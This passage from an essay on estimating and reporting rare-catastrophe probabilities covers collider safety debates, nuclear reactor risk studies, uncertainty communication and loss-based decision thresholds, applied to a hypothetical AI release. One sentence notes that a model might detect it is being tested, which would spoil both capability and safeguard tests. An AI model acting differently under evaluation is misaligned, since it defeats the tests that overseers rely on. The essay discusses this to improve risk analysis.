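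Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways these bounds could fail. For example, a strangelet that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could start a disaster on Earth, yet it would almost always decay before reaching a star. More generally, Kent argues that a bound of 2 in 100 million requires that much confidence in every assumption behind it. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

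Both teams also misinterpreted their own numbers. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk equalled their bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be 1, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such statements after Kent objected, but he believes the government had already approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version.

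Jaffe and colleagues answer that the cosmic-ray bounds were never central to their case. A catastrophe would require four separate conditions that are unlikely according to theory, and under one model of how strangelets form, the probability of making a typical dangerous one is about 2 in 10³⁵. They add that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. The theoretical argument is a good reason to think that RHIC was safe, which Kent did not deny. But the reassurance then comes mainly from theory, and nobody has measured how often theory fails in such conditions.

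A later attempt to repair the bounds also had problems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is biased evidence because only survivors can observe it. They used the Earth's late formation instead, reasoning that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilizations would have arisen earlier, and derived a limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years. Kent replies in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that if planets face a constant risk after they form, their chance of surviving for a given time is the same whether they form early or late. The Earth's formation date would then not be evidence about the risk. The objection seems correct for strangelets and black holes, though not for a disaster that would also have prevented new planets from forming.

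The argument that the LHC is safe changed while its conclusion stayed the same. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how new theories with extra dimensions of space undermined the earlier assurance that colliders could not make black holes. By 2001 some physicists predicted that the LHC might make one every second. A CERN study in 2003 accepted this possibility but argued that the black holes would evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 two physicists called it an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation. One of them, William Unruh, later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

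These revisions suggest that the chance of a gap in any one argument was far above 1 in a billion. But filling the gaps revealed no danger, which is some evidence that P(*X*|not *A*) was low.

CERN's next report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), therefore also covered black holes that don't evaporate. Cosmic rays have already produced about 100,000 times as many comparable collisions on Earth as the LHC would, but any uncharged black holes they made might have passed through the planet. White dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, would stop them. According to Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would destroy a white dwarf much faster, but white dwarfs have survived for billions of years.

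*On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) proposed black holes to which this argument would not apply and which would release harmful radiation as they grew. Plaga disputed Giddings and Mangano's initial assumptions about what microscopic black holes are like, but not their calculations.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. The overall probability could be that low only if the error term were equally small, and no argument of this kind could establish that.

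### The worst that doubt can do

Software engineers have a simple upper bound for cases where nobody can estimate P(*X*|not *A*). It comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor has doubt *x* that a failure probability is below *y*, so their confidence in the claim is 1 − *x*. In the worst case, the failure probability is as high as *y* if the claim is true and 100% if it is false. The overall probability is then

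(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.0001. The bound is 1.0099%, about a hundred times the claimed figure. If the assessor instead claims 1 in a billion with the same 99% confidence, the bound falls only to about 1%. To meet its 0.05% threshold this way, the developer would have to be about 99.95% confident that the risk is at most 0.001%.

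*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its illustrative target is a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To guarantee this with the doubt bound, a developer would need a doubt below 1 in 10 million. The paper suggests evidence such as capability tests, expert consultation and red-teaming, none of which could plausibly justify such confidence.

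The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since someone with a 1% doubt rarely thinks that failure is certain if the claim is false. Evidence about how likely failure is in that case can lower the bound considerably. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from confidence that software contains no faults. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident of this and has good evidence that the software, if faulty, fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000.

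### When a second argument helps

If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 10,000, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't lower it below that. For example, a test of a model's abilities and a test of its safeguards could both give wrong results if the model detects that it is being tested, though the developer may treat them as separate arguments.

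Kent makes this point about RHIC. The cosmic-ray bounds relied on theory, so a mistake in the theory could weaken both parts of the case. The LHC report combines two arguments better. The first is that black holes evaporate, and the second is that black holes which don't evaporate would keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and neither shows any visible harm so far. A black hole would lose its charge by a process closely related to Hawking radiation. This makes the two arguments less likely to fail together than independent ones would be. If Hawking radiation doesn't exist, the first argument fails, but black holes will probably keep their charge, so the second is more likely to hold.

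Having a second team repeat a calculation can catch arithmetic errors, but not a mistaken theory that both teams accept. Kent, like Ord and colleagues, therefore recommends a separate team to look for ways the experiment could be dangerous.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Shared causes of failure were also a central problem in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen analyzed two American nuclear plants and applied the results to 100 reactors. They estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the executive summary, they put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. They put the uncertainty in such probabilities at a factor of about 5 in either direction.

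In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that knocked out all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Rasmussen's team knew that a single cause could disable several systems, but had little data on such causes. For some pairs of failures, they took the geometric mean of the probability under complete independence and the probability under complete dependence. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 1,000, the probability that both fail is 1 in a million if they are independent and 1 in 1,000 if they are completely dependent. The geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000, but nothing about the pumps justifies using that number.

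The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group supported the use of event trees and fault trees but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that their error bounds were "greatly understated" because of inadequate data, common causes that the study team could not quantify, and questionable statistics. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly.

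Wider error bounds can raise the mean probability even if the median stays the same. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000 and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 90% interval extends by a factor of 5 in each direction, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If it extends by a factor of 25, the mean is about 1 in 3,000.

In January 1979, the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. One accident is limited evidence against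 the estimate, especially since the reactor's design differed from the two that the team had analyzed. But the accident did support the study's finding that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk.

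## How to report an estimate so that others can decide with it

The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study criticized its executive summary as well as its statistics. People who act on an estimate rarely redo the analysis, so the summary must include everything the decision depends on, which for a catastrophe probability is considerably more than a single number and a range.

### What to include

Suppose the catastrophe in the running example is an attack that the new model's help makes possible. The developer could report its estimate as follows, with invented details for the event, the period and the tests:

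| Item | The developer's report |
|---|---|
| Event | An attack using the model's help kills at least 100,000 people |
| Period | Two years from release |
| Assumed policy | Release with the present safeguards and no later withdrawal |
| Mean | 0.101% |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 0.001%, 0.001% and 1% |
| Model error | These figures leave it out. A 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, with a 5% risk if it is, would raise the mean to 0.15% |
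| Validated inputs | How often hired testers get past the safeguards. Nobody has checked the other two steps against outcomes |
| What would bring the mean below the 0.05% threshold | Credence in the second model below 4.9%, or a risk below 0.49% in that model |
| Evidence that would move the mean | If a campaign by expert testers fails, and such a failure is nine times as likely under the first model, the mean falls to 0.013% |

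The report has to state the event, period and policy because changing any of them can change the estimate many times over. Readers can use the mean to calculate the expected loss and the percentiles to judge how much they could learn from a test. In this case, the developer gives no credence to anything between 0.001% and 1%, but a reader who saw only the percentiles might imagine a smooth curve between those values. The developer should therefore describe both models.

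It also helps to know which inputs hardly matter. The first model has 90% of the developer's credence, but if its risk were zero, the mean would fall only from 0.101% to 0.1%. A critic who wants to change the decision should focus on the second model, because cutting either its credence or its risk by slightly more than half would be enough. A regulator with different values can use the same report. If the regulator thinks a catastrophe is only 500 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 0.2%, and release is better.

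When forecasters state in advance how evidence would change their estimates, others can check the numbers for consistency. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at about 1 in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk estimate to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

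Readers can check forecasts of smaller events sooner. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the probabilities of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the probability of the largest below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Their accuracy on the smaller disasters will indicate how accurate they are on the largest only if both have similar causes.

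Even an accurate number may be of little use without an account of how the event would happen. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what form it would take. Much of the demand turned out to be for laptops and game consoles. A developer that reports the steps behind its estimate, and not just their product, shows readers which safeguard would be worth improving. Lohn also suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the disaster happening.

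### Three standard formats

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Using both scales is helpful because a coin toss and a guess about an unfamiliar disease might both get 50%, with very different evidence behind them.

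Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, similarly separates likelihood from confidence. The 2015 version gives seven bands of likelihood, from "remote" (1–5%) to "nearly certain" (95–99%), and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers may confuse them. It also directs analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change it.

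Both scales are too coarse for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest band includes the probabilities from both of the developer's models, the developer's mean and its threshold, so "exceptionally unlikely" is correct whether the developer should release or delay. The directive has no term for probabilities below 1%. However, the IPCC's guidance lets authors give percentiles or a whole distribution when the evidence supports them, and catastrophe estimates need that option.

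"Low confidence" is also ambiguous. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. The last is most relevant to whether to run a test before deciding. If the stated likelihood is already a mean over everything the analyst is unsure about, readers should not raise or lower it again because confidence is low.

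In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (1996) sorts risk analyses into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how they treat uncertainty. At level 0 the analyst only identifies a hazard. At level 1 the analyst works out the worst case, at level 2 a plausible upper bound, and at level 3 a best estimate. At level 4 the analyst calculates one curve for the probability of each size of loss, averaging over competing models, and at level 5 shows a separate curve for each model. The higher levels cost more, and a decision may not need them. For example, if a cheap valve would remove a hazard, knowing that the hazard exists may be enough to justify installing it.

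| Format | The developer's estimate | Does it show which side of 0.05% the mean is on? |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC scales | Exceptionally unlikely, low confidence | No |
| Directive 203 | Below the lowest band, low confidence | No |
| Paté-Cornell, level 2 | At most 1% | No |
| Paté-Cornell, level 3 | 0.001%, the likeliest value | It suggests the wrong side |
| Paté-Cornell, level 4 | 0.101% | Yes |
| Paté-Cornell, level 5 | 90% credence in 0.001%, 10% in 1% | Yes, and it shows why |

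### How readers interpret words and ranges

Words for probabilities mean different things to different people, including experts. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, an intelligence official, had meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, they gave figures from 20% to 80%.

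Readers understand a probability term better when its numerical range is printed beside it than when the range is in a table elsewhere. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203. Without definitions, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Letting them open a table of definitions, or hover over a term to see one, made little difference. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised the match to 66%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's terms on 25 samples of people from 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words reduced the error. A reader who makes this error about a rare catastrophe will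 overestimate the risk.

Many officials and scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the changes compared with the single number, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

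| Measure | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the number | −0.17 (could be chance) | −0.75 |
| Trust in the writers | +0.02 (could be chance) | −0.28 |

The range therefore conveyed some uncertainty while reducing trust little or not at all. A second experiment, on unemployment only, confirmed most of these results, but the verbal warning no longer reduced trust in the writers. In that experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also made some ranges half as wide and others twice as wide, with no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers unfamiliar with a subject may be unable to tell a wide range from a narrow one, so a report on a catastrophe should also show where the decision threshold lies relative to the range.

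Later work largely agrees. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but had no effect on trust in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range to a projection of future deaths also had little effect on trust. But Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

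Averages can also hide opposite reactions to a range. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants across several studies saw ranges for environmental health risks as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

None of these experiments used a range as wide as the developer's. The top of the unemployment range was 10% above the bottom, and the top of the COVID-19 range was 3.4 times the bottom, whereas the developer's second model gives 1,000 times the risk of its first. Readers may not be as tolerant of such a wide range. The results still support giving numbers where possible instead of only saying that the estimate is uncertain.

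When an expert gives a probability, readers also tend to infer that it came from an established procedure. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) observes that most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, do come from one. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05%, then admitted to having guessed, would feel misled even if the guess was sincere. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10% estimate and urges AI researchers to explain the dangers without a number.

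That would avoid false authority, but the audience would have to interpret phrases like "a serious risk", which would bring the problems that Wintle and colleagues measured. Valentine suggests warning that no good model exists before giving the number, but expects people to quote the number without the warning. Putting both in one short clause, such as "my guess, with no model behind it, is 10%", might make the warning harder to leave out.

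### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

In a 2024 essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that public policy should not use probabilities of extinction from AI, because these estimates lack any justification that a skeptic would have to accept. A forecaster could justify an estimate with similar past cases, a tested theory, or a personal record of accurate forecasts, but they say all three fail for extinction from AI. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, a practice that the blogger Scott Alexander defends in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

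Narayanan and Kapoor are especially doubtful about individual forecasters' track records, because a record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

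These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. We could therefore, in principle, detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. But the forecasting tournament described earlier had only 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, and skill at predicting other kinds of rare events might not carry over to extinction.

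Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of their range. They acknowledge in a note that a forecaster with definite credences over that range does best by reporting the mean. For the developer, the mean is 0.101%, which is far above the median but is the right number to use in the decision.

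Their political argument, which does not depend on any of these calculations, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The argument is especially strong when a policy burdens some people more than others, as restricting open releases of AI models would. Numbers can also give officials a false sense of shared understanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%.

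A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. They answer that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is a judgment about which mistake is worse, not an estimate of the risk.

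Governments have good reason to start with policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The developer's choice is different, because delaying a harmless release causes a loss. If the losses from delay and from catastrophe are the only considerations, approving the release implies a belief that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.05%. An official who approves it because of a right to publish software implies no probability, but should say that the decision rests on that right.

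Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that "negligible" is also an estimate. She argues that tracking a number over time is more informative than reading commentary. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and on February 11, 2022, they gave 70%, while *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera published articles predicting that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This is only one case that supports her argument, and past wars gave those forecasters much more evidence than anyone has for AI extinction.

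Another reader asked what an estimate should assume about human action. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already work on controlling their systems because customers want products that follow instructions. So it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI as a whole. The problem is smaller for a single release, where the developer can specify the safeguards and compare release with delay.

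Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against an extinction figure given without a date, policy or reasoning, but weaker against an estimate for one release that identifies its untested inputs and shows how they affect the decision. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they favor forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which forecasters can build a track record.

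### Whether caution belongs in the estimate

The philosopher Richard Rudner held that scientists can't leave judgments about the seriousness of mistakes to politicians. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction.

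Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different losses, so no single standard of acceptance could suit all of them. For example, the evidence that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for treating animals but not children. The developer and the regulator with the 0.2% threshold can likewise share one estimate and still choose differently.

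Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 0.101% has accepted the hypothesis that 0.101% is correct. Jeffrey denied this, because having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about that degree of belief.

Heather Douglas moved the dispute to decisions that scientists make before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses experiments in which researchers fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists who later re-examined the liver slides counted different numbers of tumors. Counting a borderline slide as cancerous risks a false alarm, and counting it as healthy risks a miss. AI testers face the same choice when they grade an ambiguous answer as harmful or harmless. They could give each answer a probability instead, but nobody can do this for every choice in a large study.

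In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele argues that reporting requires such choices too, because advisers must fit their beliefs into the format policymakers use. An expert whose credence is spread on both sides of 1% has to choose between the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" and "very unlikely". If the evidence doesn't settle which is better, the expert has to consider whether it would be worse to alarm readers or to reassure them. A finer scale makes these choices less important but doesn't remove them.

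Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid value judgments by weakening their claims to ranges, possibilities and conditional statements so well supported that nobody would question them, whatever the stakes. But a claim weakened this way may be too weak to use. "Between 0.001% and 1%" may be safe to assert, but the threshold lies inside that range, so it doesn't settle the decision. Conditional claims are more useful because readers can supply their own credence. For example, "If credence in the second model is above 4.9%, delay has the lower expected loss" follows from arithmetic once the losses and the two models' probabilities are given.

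Douglas and Steele are probably right that some value judgments will remain in any real estimate, but that isn't a reason for analysts to add caution wherever they can. Analysts can instead disclose the important choices and repeat the calculation with borderline cases counted the other way. If the mean stays on the same side of the threshold, how those cases were counted made no difference to the decision.

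### Different penalties, different numbers

The best single number to report depends on the penalty for getting it wrong. Suppose the true probability is *p* and the analyst reports *r*:

| Penalty | Best report | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (*p* − *r*)² | Mean | 0.101% |
| Absolute error, \|*p* − *r*\| | Median | 0.001% |
| *k* × (*p* − *r*) if *r* is too low, *r* − *p* if it is too high | The quantile at *k*/(*k* + 1) | 1% if *k* is above 9 |

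A quantile is the value that *p* has a given chance of being at or below. To derive the last row, let *F* be the chance that *p* is below the reported value *r*. Raising *r* slightly increases the loss by 1 per unit if *p* is below *r* and reduces it by *k* per unit if *p* is above *r*. The expected loss is smallest when these effects balance, at *F* = *k* × (1 − *F*), which gives *F* = *k*/(*k* + 1). The best report is therefore the 95th percentile if underestimating is 19 times as bad as overestimating, and the 99th if it is 99 times as bad.

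Even for a catastrophe, the report should give the mean rather than a higher number, because the developer loses when the report leads to the wrong choice, not in proportion to the distance between *p* and *r*. Whatever a reader's threshold, they should delay when the mean is above it and release when the mean is below it, so reporting the mean leads every reader to the better choice. Any other number will mislead a reader whose threshold lies between that number and the mean.

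The developer's threshold is as low as 0.05% because a catastrophe is 2,000 times as bad as a delay. The threshold already accounts for how bad a catastrophe would be, so comparing it with an upper quantile instead of the mean adds caution a second time. Suppose the developer's credence in the second model is only 2%. The mean is then 0.021%, and release has an expected loss of 0.42 units, compared with 1 for delay. But the 99th percentile is still 1%, so a developer who compares it with the threshold will delay and lose an average of 0.58 units more than by releasing. With a mean of 0.021%, delay would be the better choice only if a catastrophe were at least 4,800 times as bad as a delay, more than twice the ratio the developer stated.

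An upper quantile isn't reliably cautious. If the developer gives 4% credence to a model in which the risk is 5%, and 96% to one in which it is 0.001%, the 95th percentile is 0.001% but the mean is 0.201%, four times the threshold. A developer who relied on the 95th percentile would release and incur an expected loss of about 4 units.

Caution can also build up unnoticed in a chain of estimates. In the earlier example of three independent factors, each has a 90% interval from a third of its central value to three times it. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for every factor gets a result 27 times the central estimate. That result is at about the 99.8th percentile of the product, whose 95th percentile is only 6.7 times the central estimate. If every team in a company adds its own safety margin without telling the next, nobody will know how cautious the final number is.

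Some decision rules deliberately require more confidence as the stakes rise. Such a rule should replace the comparison between the mean and a threshold based on losses, because using both applies the extra caution twice. An analyst who has to supply an upper quantile for such a rule should label it and give the mean beside it, since readers can't work out one from the other. In the developer's two-model case, the 99th percentile is 1% whether credence in the second model is 2% or 50%, but the mean rises from 0.021% to 0.5%.

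## Deriving a threshold from the losses

The developer's 0.05% threshold came from a loss table with simple entries. The same reasoning works for any two actions and two states of the world, and it shows which losses matter.

### The two-action rule

| Action | Loss if the release would be harmless | Loss if the release would cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | *a* | *b* |
| Delay | *c* | *d* |

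If *p* is the probability that release causes a catastrophe, delay has the lower expected loss when

(1 − *p*)*c* + *pd* < (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, or (1 − *p*)(*c* − *a*) < *p*(*b* − *d*)

The difference *c* − *a* is the cost of a false alarm, *C*₁, and *b* − *d* is the cost of a miss, *C*₂. The developer should therefore hold back when

*p* > *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The threshold depends only on the difference between the two losses in each column. For example, the money already spent on training the model adds the same amount to all four entries, so it cancels.

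In the running example, *C*₁ is 1 and *C*₂ is 1,999, because a developer that releases a dangerous model loses 2,000 units but avoids the 1-unit loss from delay. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1,999), or 0.05%. Using 2,000 for *C*₂ would barely change the threshold here, but the error would matter more if the losses were closer together. If the loss from a catastrophe were only three times the loss from a delay, the correct threshold would be 1/3, but using the full catastrophe loss for *C*₂ would give 1/4.

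The threshold for acting is 50% only if a miss and a false alarm cause equal losses. It falls to 10% if the loss from a miss is 9 times the loss from a false alarm, and to 1% if it is 99 times. Someone who refuses to act until a disaster is "more likely than not" is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

This rule is a simple case of the statistical decision theory in Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which treats a statistical test as a choice between actions with different losses. Wald did not assume that the statistician could give each state a probability, and he paid particular attention to rules that minimize the worst expected loss. But he showed that, when there are only a few possible states, any rule that no alternative beats minimizes expected loss for some set of probabilities.

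Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). Suppose a doctor must decide, without further tests, whether to treat a patient. If treatment helps a patient with the disease nine times as much as it harms a patient without it, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. At exactly 10%, nine out of ten treated patients would not have the disease, and the total harm to them would equal the benefit to the tenth. Pauker and Kassirer later added separate thresholds for deciding whether to test first.

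In odds form, the rule is to hold back when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *C*₁/*C*₂. This form is convenient because evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Kaur uses it to work out how strong a clean test result must be. Its likelihood ratio must be at most *C*₁/*C*₂ divided by the odds before the test.

From the expected losses given earlier for the developer's two models, *C*₂ = 20 − 1 = 19 and *C*₁ = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The threshold odds are therefore 0.98/19, or about 0.052, which matches the 4.9% credence in the second model found earlier. The developer starts at odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111, so it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.46 or less to reach the threshold. The failed expert campaign, with a ratio of 0.11, would be enough.

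### Risk removed, not level of risk

So far, delay has removed the whole risk. In practice, a developer may spend the delay on safeguards that only partly work, or a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. Suppose delay costs *D*, a catastrophe costs *L*, and delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *p*′. The expected loss is *pL* for release and *D* + *p*′*L* for delay, so delay is better when

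(*p* − *p*′) × *L* > *D*

The threshold of *D*/*L* therefore applies to the risk removed, and to the level of risk only if *p*′ is zero. In the running example, delay must remove at least 0.05 percentage points, about half of the developer's 0.101%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the second model, which puts the risk at 1%. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if, were that model correct, it would cut the risk to about 0.5% or less.

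A high risk may not justify a pause if pausing would barely reduce it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody's AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, and that its competitors are a few weeks behind. Pausing its own release might lower that risk only to 9.98%. With the same losses as before, the pause reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.0002 × 2,000, or 0.4 units, but causes a loss of 1 unit. The developer should therefore release, even though the risk is 200 times the original threshold.

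A pause by all the leading developers could be very different. Suppose it costs 5 units and lowers the risk from 10% to 6%:

| Choice | Risk without the delay | Risk with it | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, delay removes all the risk | 0.101% | 0 | 2.02 units | 1 unit | Delay |
| Running example, delay removes 40% of it | 0.101% | 0.061% | 0.81 units | 1 unit | Release |
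| One developer pauses alone | 10% | 9.98% | 0.4 units | 1 unit | Release |
| All leading developers pause | 10% | 6% | 80 units | 5 units | Pause |

A developer that refuses to pause alone can therefore consistently support a joint pause, and a government that can impose one should not judge it by what a single company could achieve. The argument for releasing is also convenient for the developer, and every competitor can use it. The estimate that pausing alone would lower the risk by only 0.02 percentage points needs evidence. It would be too low if competitors were likely to slow down in response. But a pause could also put a less careful company in the lead and raise the risk, in which case no loss ratio would justify pausing.

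Both probabilities must cover the same event and period, whoever causes the event. A developer that counts only disasters caused by its own model will conclude that delay removes all the risk, even if a competitor's model would soon make the same attack possible. Using a short period can also exaggerate the benefit of delay, because if the model will be just as dangerous afterward, waiting may only postpone the disaster until after the period ends.

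Homeland Security Newswire objects that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction. A pause is worth at most the reduction in risk times the loss, (*p* − *p*′) × *L*, so an enormous loss does not justify a pause that removes no risk. But if *L* is enormous and the estimated reduction is tiny and untested, this is another case of Pascal's mugging, and the people proposing the pause should have to defend that estimate as well as the size of the loss.

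### How high to build a dike

A government building dikes can choose any height, so it needs more than a rule for choosing between two actions. In February 1953, a storm flood in the southwestern Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people and broke through the dikes in 67 places. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes high enough for the worst flood on record. After the disaster, van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, calculated the height that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected damage.

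Tide records from 1888 onward showed no sign of an upper limit on the height of a flood. Instead, the yearly probability that the sea would exceed a given level fell by a constant factor with each additional meter. If *p*₀ is the present yearly probability of a flood, raising the dikes by *X* meters lowers it to

*p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*αX*)

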